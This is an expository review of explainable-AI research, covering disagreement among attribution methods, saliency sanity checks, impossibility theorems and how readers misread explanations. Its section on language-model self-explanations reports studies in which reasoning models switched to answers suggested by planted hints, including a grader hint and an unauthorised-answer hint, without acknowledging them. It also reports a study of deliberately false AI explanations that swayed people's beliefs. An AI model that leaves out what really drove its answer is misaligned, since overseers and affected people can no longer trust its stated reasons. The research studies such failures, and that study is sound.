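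For a neural network trained on the seven COMPAS features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which have 20 features. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the importance of regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

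Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain slope of the model and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, while integrated gradients and a method that multiplies the slope by the feature's value measure how much the feature has contributed. On the COMPAS data, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but agreement across the pairs was poor. This difference in what they measure cannot explain all of the disagreement, which was at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler logistic regression models. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may be failing in different ways as models become harder to describe.

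In the same study, 25 researchers and practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and the slope-times-value method in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because the correct explanation of a model with a hidden fault looks wrong.

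The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to settle disagreements. It comes from the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the profession, but it shows that experienced users had no shared procedure.

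*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. The developer can set how much weight agreement gets in training. More agreement spares users a confusing choice between explanations, but it is weak evidence that either explanation is faithful to the model, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Image explanations that barely depend on the model

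The explanations of image models that doctors and engineers see are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. A map that outlines the tumour or the bird looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend on the model at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the model should change. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. These labels have no real link to the images, so the new network's maps should also differ from the original's.

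Plain slopes and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, failed, and so did a method that combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. People could still make out the bird after many layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down, which someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed.

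Later work disputes how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, the outline of the bird may be the correct explanation for many networks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising a network's layers from the top down.

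The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model and takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomising the model's parameters as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The test doesn't establish this, because a map that changes with the parameters depends on them in some way but may still mark the wrong pixels.

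### Faults that nobody is looking for

One of the main hopes for explanation tools is that they will reveal when a model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting cues. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children in the youngest age group and trained a network to estimate age group. They counted a network as relying on the cue only if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its prediction to that group for more than 85% of them. Because they knew what the network used, they knew what a correct map should show.

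When the tag was in the image, the maps marked it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from a normal network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer who saw the tag marked would have had trouble telling a faulty network from a sound one. The methods did poorly on a third kind of cue, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

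A cue that nobody suspects is harder to detect. The engineer will then probably look at ordinary X-rays, which don't contain the tag, so a map cannot highlight it. In these images, the methods gave no conclusive sign of the fault.

In a study from the same paper, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Without a warning about cues, people who saw any of three kinds of explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among those who saw only its predictions. The explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. With a warning, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model depends on a concept that the user names, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't know which concept to name.

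*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective. Both papers tested planted cues, and Adebayo and Muelly's group used only images, so neither result necessarily holds for credit data. The 2022 experiments support a limited use of explanation tools for visible cues that someone already suspects. The engineer should run the tool on an image that contains the cue and use it to explain the label the cue points to.

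### What the impossibility theorems prove

The evidence so far comes from particular models, and a better method might have done well on them. In a 2024 PNAS paper, Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result about every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference. A method is linear if, when the model just adds up one function per feature, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

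The theorem applies when someone uses the numbers to infer how the output would change if one feature moved within some range around the applicant's value. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously in that range and that the reference includes values outside it. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way inside the range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible.

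A model with debt as its only feature shows why the inference fails. Completeness means that debt's number must equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 60 and the average is 40, debt gets +20. Paying off £500 would lower her score if the model's curve is rising at her level of debt, and raise it if the curve is falling there. In either case, the rest of the curve can be drawn so that the average stays at 40, which makes the explanation "debt, +20" both times.

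Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is always possible under their assumptions. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model in the family has both. Now suppose someone uses the attributions to test whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. The theorem states that

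specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, with one half for each. So the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing when used to advise someone which way to change a feature or to check whether the model responds to it.

This result concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence about models that were not designed to produce misleading attributions. They proved that, under certain references, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of curves drawn at random from a very simple one-feature family. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications, and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all cases. On tabular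 data, plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both tasks concern small changes near the applicant. On images, no method did much better than chance.

The experiments used small networks and did not include boosted trees, the most common models in UK finance. The theorem as stated does not cover trees either, because their scores change in steps. But enough small steps can closely approximate any curve, so a lender that uses trees should not assume it avoids the problem.

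Several uses survive. SHAP still correctly divides the gap between a score and its reference, since the theorem concerns only what people infer from that division. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For very small changes, the model's slope at the applicant's values gives a reliable answer. For larger changes, the user can skip attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. If n is the number of trials, δ the size of the range, ε the smallest change in output that matters and L the limit on the slope, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

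1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With a slope limit of 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five trials detect the effect of a single feature 92% of the time. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features can act together. With ten features, it takes about 20,000 trials to reach a detection rate of roughly 90%. For the two-question credit model, four runs are enough to show everything it does.

### Why there is usually no true explanation to check against

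An attribution usually can't be checked against anything, whereas a prediction can be compared with what later happened. In the credit model, SHAP splits the 20-point interaction evenly between the two features, while LIME with the narrow neighbourhood counts it in full for both. The formula doesn't divide those points between the features, so no further fact about the model would show that either method is mistaken.

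Researchers can partly test explanation methods by planting a cue, as in the X-ray experiments, or by explaining a model whose workings they can read. Both tests have a known answer, but the conditions are unusually convenient, and a method that succeeds there may still fail on the model a bank uses. Researchers can also remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, and see whether accuracy falls. Krishna and colleagues note that users often lack the access to the model that this requires. Retraining also produces a new model, which may rely on different features from the original.

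In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If a simple second model matched the complex one completely, they reason, the complex model would not need explaining. The paper, which has more than forty authors including Alvarez-Melis, proposes that experts verify a system's outputs instead of asking for explanations of them. It accepts that the tools have secondary uses such as debugging.

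The argument is strong against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against an explanation limited to one claim. "With low debt, your score would have been 30" leaves out most of what the model does, but anyone who can run the model can quickly check whether it is true. Running the model is not enough to check a claim about a feature's share of the output, because such a claim is true only relative to a rule for dividing the output among features.

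### Attribution is not cause

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model. Afroogh and colleagues note that "explanation" in this field generally means how a model works rather than how the world works, and the two are easy to confuse because the model's features have everyday names.

Suppose most late payments in the lender's records followed a job loss, and the job loss caused the defaults. The model has no feature for employment, so it gives weight to late payments instead. If the applicant sets up automatic payments to avoid another late mark, her risk score will eventually fall, but she may be no more likely to repay. The attribution would mislead anyone who used it to reduce defaults, even though it was right about the score.

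Medical examples show the gap more clearly. Adebayo and Muelly's group cite a network trained to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. An explanation that named the scanner would have been faithful to the network, even though the type of scanner does not cause fractures. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion depends on two inferences, one from the Shapley values to how the model's output would change and another from the output to real patients. The theorem undermines the first inference. Even if the first were sound, the second would need evidence about causes, such as an experiment or a defensible causal model.

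### Choosing among valid explanations

Some of the conflicts above are errors, such as a map that stays the same when the network is random. Others remain when every tool works as designed. In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) treat the choice between explanations as a problem of its own. They argue that users start with a question in ordinary words, while most systems require someone to pick a technique. A person who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual, but may not know the term or that the option exists. Vlases and Morrison propose that a language model read the question and pass it to a suitable tool. They sketch a version for medical images with four techniques, but have not yet tested it with users.

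This would help with disagreements that come from using the wrong tool for the question, but it would not settle the choice in the credit example. If a refused applicant asks which of her problems counted most and the system correctly picks SHAP, the four rows in the table still give different main reasons. The lender will usually choose between them, and it has an interest in how the refusal looks. Unless the explanation includes the reference used, the applicant cannot know that there was a choice.

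## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

An organisation can ask a language model to explain its own decision instead of choosing between SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Given a loan application, it can recommend refusal and write a paragraph justifying the recommendation in everyday words. Afroogh and colleagues call such a paragraph a self-explanation.

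A language model's explanation of its own decision is more output from the model, whereas SHAP and LIME calculate their numbers from a model's outputs. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a language model generates its reasons by the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about how that process went, so the reasons are unlikely to come from introspection. If the model writes that an applicant's debt is too high, debt may well have determined the recommendation, but the model could have written the same sentence if something else had.

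### Reasons before the answer, after it, or about another model

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Each piece of text becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but the answer does not always depend on it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

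A model can also answer first and justify the answer afterwards. Such a justification cannot have affected the answer, and a model can write one for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. Users may not know which kind of text they are reading. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

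Finally, a language model can describe a different model. A lender might run SHAP on its credit model and have a language model turn the values into a letter. The letter is then based on a measurement, although the language model may report it wrongly.

### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

The standard test of faithfulness is to add something to the input that should not affect the decision. Suppose a language model recommends approving a loan. A tester adds the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal" and runs the application again. If the model now recommends refusal and gives high debt as the reason, its explanation leaves out what changed the recommendation, because the debt was the same both times.

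Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young reports that they used cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the test to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

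Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

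Young also marked the same cases in another way, by searching for telltale words and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods often gave very different rates of acknowledgement:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
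| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor, probably because the word search counts any mention of him. Reasoning that notes his opinion and then claims to reach the same answer independently would pass the word search, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint could fail it. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% from the Anthropic study. He attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A percentage from such a test is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the marking rule.

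Models were least open about a supposed earlier answer and an expert's opinion when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. This is worrying for decisions about people because case files often contain a previous decision or a colleague's view.

The final answer is usually less informative than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. A deployer that shows or stores only the final answer can lose the only passage that mentions the hint.

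Critics doubt that these tests measure faithfulness well. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its answer. A tester who compares single runs may wrongly attribute a changed answer to the hint. Young used settings meant to make runs repeatable, but ran each version only once.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add that the test works only on models that hints can sway, so it will apply to fewer cases as models improve. That had not yet happened with the models Young tested. Hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of each model's answers on average, and the most easily swayed model, Qwen3.5-27B, was one of the newest.

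### Whether the reasons help people predict the model

Mayne and colleagues propose a different test. A faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave a model a case and recorded its answer and explanation. Other language models, acting as predictors, then guessed its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the predictors' accuracy, the score is

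(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors and the score is 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks came from seven datasets. One task was to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, occupation, education and other facts. Others concerned heart disease and diabetes. The similar cases came from the same data and differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5%.

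A plausible explanation might help predictors regardless of which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues also gave them explanations by unrelated models that had reached the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. They take this as evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, which counts against the view that self-explanations involve no introspection. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the unrelated models' scored 31.7%, so most of the benefit came from having any plausible explanation of the answer.

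Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. A reader of the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered. In the income task, however, changes in race, sex and age did not make misleading explanations more likely, though changes in education and occupation did. Mayne and colleagues also warn that the score, which is an average, may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious.

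Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions to test whether a model's explanations of its own answers help people and language models predict its behavior. The explanations improved the predictions of both. When language models made the predictions, explanations written before the answer were no more useful than those written afterwards. For the weaker of the two predictor models, accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points with explanations written before the answer and 31.5 with those written afterwards.

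Some self-explanations are specific enough to check directly. A tester can ask a model what change to the input would reverse its answer, make that change and run the model again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) ran such checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the stated change worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, so a model that is good at naming a change that works may still leave out what influenced its answer.

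### How wrong explanations persuade

Readers usually see one explanation and no test results. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that explanation is false. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. Roughly half the participants saw only the label, and the others also saw an explanation. Some labels were deliberately wrong.

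A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Explanations were less convincing when their claims did not logically support the conclusion.

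The explanations came from GPT-3, a much older model, and the researchers selected the best ones. The experiment therefore shows the effect a well-made false explanation can have, but it doesn't measure how often a language model produces one.

Palod and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek R1, and asked high-school graduates to judge its answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. With no explanation, participants accepted 61% of the correct answers and, based on the accuracy figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that gave arguments for the answer, they accepted 75% of the correct answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that gave arguments on both sides, they accepted 68% of the correct answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

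Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because these explanations raised acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. Presenting both sides looks promising, but it needs a larger trial.

Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. People who also saw explanations from a language model agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%, which still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. One likely reason the explanations helped is that an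 LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so readers can check the explanation against the text.

A reader's opinion of an explanation is a poor substitute for such measurements. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why a model had classed a product review as fake. The 166 participants found a language model's explanations easier to understand, more trustworthy and more persuasive than highlighted words. But the false explanations of headlines were also persuasive.

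### Language models as narrators of other tools

The fake-review study also illustrates a risk of using a language model to explain another system. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then instructed the language model to refer to the cues those people used, such as whether a review contained details of real experience. This makes an explanation easier to follow, but the explanation may mention a cue because readers expect it, even if the classifier gave it little weight.

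Herrewijnen and colleagues support using language models to put faithful but technical explanations into plain words. They cite Serafim and colleagues, who found that language models can distort the original explanation by reading too much into it, leaving things out or inventing causal claims. Given the refused applicant's Shapley values of 30 for her late payment and 20 for her debt, a language model might write, "Your late payment was the main reason for the refusal, and reducing your debt would take 20 points off your score." This doesn't mention that the values compare her with an applicant who has neither problem. It also misstates the effect of reducing her debt, because low debt would take 30 points off her score.

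Unlike a self-explanation, this text can be checked against a source. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the language model may write, giving its output a fixed structure and verifying the result before anyone sees it. A program can easily check whether the numbers and feature names match, but a sentence that uses the right number to make the wrong claim, like the one about debt, is harder to catch. A lender could allow statements about the effect of a change only when it has run the credit model on that change. None of these checks would reveal that the Shapley values themselves were misleading.

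### What a deployer can infer

Mayne and colleagues value self-explanations because people can read them and ask follow-up questions. An applicant who does not understand "adverse payment history" can ask the model what it means, which she could not do with a chart of Shapley values. However, the model also generates its replies, so they need the same scrutiny as the original explanation.

Self-explanations can also point to evidence. If a model writes that the March bank statement shows a returned payment, the loan officer can check the statement. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating such text as an argument for a person to assess rather than as an account of how the model reached its output. In medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor would decide. A good argument can help a decision-maker even if it played no part in the model's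 prediction. But it is not enough for an applicant who asks why the lender refused her, because she needs to know what determined the result.

A lender cannot conclude that a language model ignored postcodes just because the reasons it gives never mention them. To find out, the lender has to change the postcode in many applications, run each version several times and compare the results with those from harmless edits, such as different punctuation. If the reasons do mention a postcode, that is a good reason to run this test, but it does not prove that the postcode changed the recommendation.

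The lender can test a stated reason in a similar way, by lowering the applicant's debt and running the application again. If the model now recommends approval, debt made a difference. If it still recommends refusal, the stated reason may be false, or the late payment may have been enough for a refusal by itself. The lender can distinguish these possibilities by changing each fact separately and then both together.

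The results apply only to the version of the model that the lender tested. Young suggests that an update to DeepSeek-R1 may be another reason his results differed from the Anthropic study's. He used the model through an outside service, as many deployers do, and a supplier can change such a model without the deployer doing anything.

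## How readers misunderstand explanations

A lender can run all of these tests, give only faithful explanations and still leave readers with false beliefs about the model. For example, the refused applicant may see that SHAP attributes 20 points to her debt and expect her score to fall by 20 if she clears it, although it would fall by 30.

### What data scientists took the charts to mean

Data scientists build the models and run the tools, so they ought to be the best-prepared readers. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model, an explanation tool and a printed tutorial. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five of the data scientists used SHAP on a gradient boosting model, and six used a generalised additive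 model, whose charts show the effect of each feature directly.

The researchers had planted faults in the data, based on problems that data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate filling in missing values with an average. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, which can make each look less important than it is. Three questioned the arbitrary bands for working hours, and one saw that three categories of federal employee were duplicates. Participants did better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that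 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant could not say why there was a jump at 38 but decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. The chart accurately showed the model's behavior, but the participant mistook the jump for a fact about incomes.

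Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools, and asked what the axes of the charts represented. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately, 16.4% were partly right, 23.4% just repeated its title, and 54.6% did not understand it. For charts of the whole model, only 1.9% described it accurately. Those who misunderstood often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. On the credit model, such a reader might take "late payment: 30" to mean the applicant scored 30, and wonder why the lender refused someone below its limit of 40.

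About half of those surveyed saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, so they were paying some attention to the content. But they found the explanations just as reasonable and considered the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model closer to ready than not.

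More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who used the generalised additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. This gives some support to interpretable models, but the two groups saw differently designed charts as well as different models.

This study had no group without explanation tools, so it could not show whether the tools made things worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, included such a group in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Participants answered questions about the census data, which again contained the false ages and the duplicated education feature. The control group got an ordinary model, with hints on how to produce explanations themselves. People who received ready-made charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the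 control group and were 17% less accurate.

Some of the time saved is unsurprising, because the control group had to find or write code. The lower accuracy is harder to excuse. The researchers attribute it to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. They had expected interactive tools to encourage closer study, but these did not solve the problem, and participants found them more tiring.

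### Understanding that fades under questioning

People without technical training can also feel that they understand more than they do. Studies have found that people rate their knowledge of everyday things such as bicycles and tides quite highly, then lower the rating after trying to explain how these things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion.

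In the study, 40 participants in sessions with a researcher and 107 crowd workers online acted as private lenders on a loan platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The shading of each cell showed the Shapley value of that feature. From these local explanations, participants had to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

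Chromik and colleagues suggest two reasons for the illusion. A reader who can name the features and say what they did in a few cases may believe that she knows how the model combines them. She may also remember those cases as a general rule. SHAP makes both mistakes easy because it combines each feature's own effect and its interactions into a single number. A reader who knows that the reference applicant scores 10 and that the refused applicant's late payment contributed 30 might expect anyone with a late payment and low debt to score 40 and be refused. But the model gives such an applicant 30, and the lender approves the application.

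When people rate their understanding lower after being questioned, a rating collected before any questions is hard to rely on. The drop does not prove that the first rating was too high, since hard questions can also unsettle someone who understood fairly well.

Explanations may need even less content to gain people's trust than to make them feel they understand. Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to comply with a request that comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer looked for the same effect in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" ones, which looked like explanations but had no content. A lender's placebic explanation might be "We refused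 your application because our system assessed your details."

Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations may produce a level of trust similar to that of real ones. With only 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in trust. It still gives researchers a reason to include a placebic group when they claim that an explanation increased trust, since without one they cannot tell whether the explanation's content contributed to the increase.

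Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system unfairly. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use an image classifier and then judge its accuracy. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, and this effect was independent of the accuracy they had observed. They mixed up how accurate the classifier had been with whether it would stay accurate elsewhere. Suspicion about the latter may be justified when a model gets right answers from strange cues, since those cues could fail in other settings.

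### Conclusions the explanation does not support

Readers often understand the information they are given and then infer something else from it. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The participants studied the case of a man called Alex, who had applied for a higher credit limit. A neural network with six features had given his application a score of 31.

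Participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and individual curves showing how his score would change with each feature. For each explanation, the researchers asked which features had mattered most, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt him, what would happen if that feature increased, and what he could change to reach 50. No single explanation contained the answers to all four questions. Participants rarely said an answer was missing. Most made an assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that.

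| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Participants, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | A feature's number shows how the score would change if the feature increased | 4 |
| SHAP values | The signs show what Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The features to be changed are the ones that mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the feature helped or hurt him | 4 |
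| Individual curves | The feature with the steepest curve mattered most | 9 |
| Individual curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 |

In both mistakes about SHAP values, readers treat an attribution as advice. One participant reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex needed to raise them. This may be true, but the SHAP values do not establish it. A reader who made the common mistake about counterfactuals would also misunderstand the credit example. The lender might tell the refused applicant to reduce her debt because she can change that, even though SHAP attributes more of her score to her late payment.

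Readers can also overinterpret an attribution by treating it as a cause in the world. One data scientist in the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues saw that the model predicted higher incomes for widowed people and remarked that they are more likely to inherit. The chart showed only how the model used marital status. The participant added inheritance as a reason why the model should be right.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. An explanation hides the details of how it was produced, which makes it easier to read. Readers who want only what the explanation shows do not need those details. Readers who infer something more need the details to know whether their inference is valid, and because they cannot see them, they guess. On this account, the same explanation can be adequate for one question and misleading for another.

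To supply the missing information, the researchers showed participants all three explanations together, which between them answered every question. Many participants kept using the one they found most intuitive. One had ranked the features by their curves, found that the SHAP values appeared to agree, and took this as proof that her way of reading the curves was valid. Another could not make sense of the SHAP values and ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. After reading about SHAP, one participant still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones, because nobody had told him this was wrong.

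### Correcting the reader in conversation

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that corrects the mistake before answering the question. The researchers described each explanation's purpose, how a tool produces it and what users cannot infer from it. When a user asks a question, a language model compares it with the description of the explanation on the screen. If that explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and presents one that can. For example, if a user looking at a curve asks which feature is most important, the chatbot may reply that the curve shows how the score responds to changes in one feature, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. Ordinary software calculates the values in the explanations, so the language model does not invent them.

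In the online test, 316 people saw either SHAP values or individual curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it conveyed. A second used a restricted chatbot that told them why they could not answer a question from the explanation but offered no alternative. A third used the full chatbot. Participants in both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. All three groups then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

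| Unanswerable questions recognised | SHAP values | Individual curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that gave limits only | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without help, people usually drew a conclusion that the explanation could not support. They did much better on questions they could answer from the explanation, getting 67.6% correct for SHAP values. This rose to 80.4% in the full version, which suggests that participants had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

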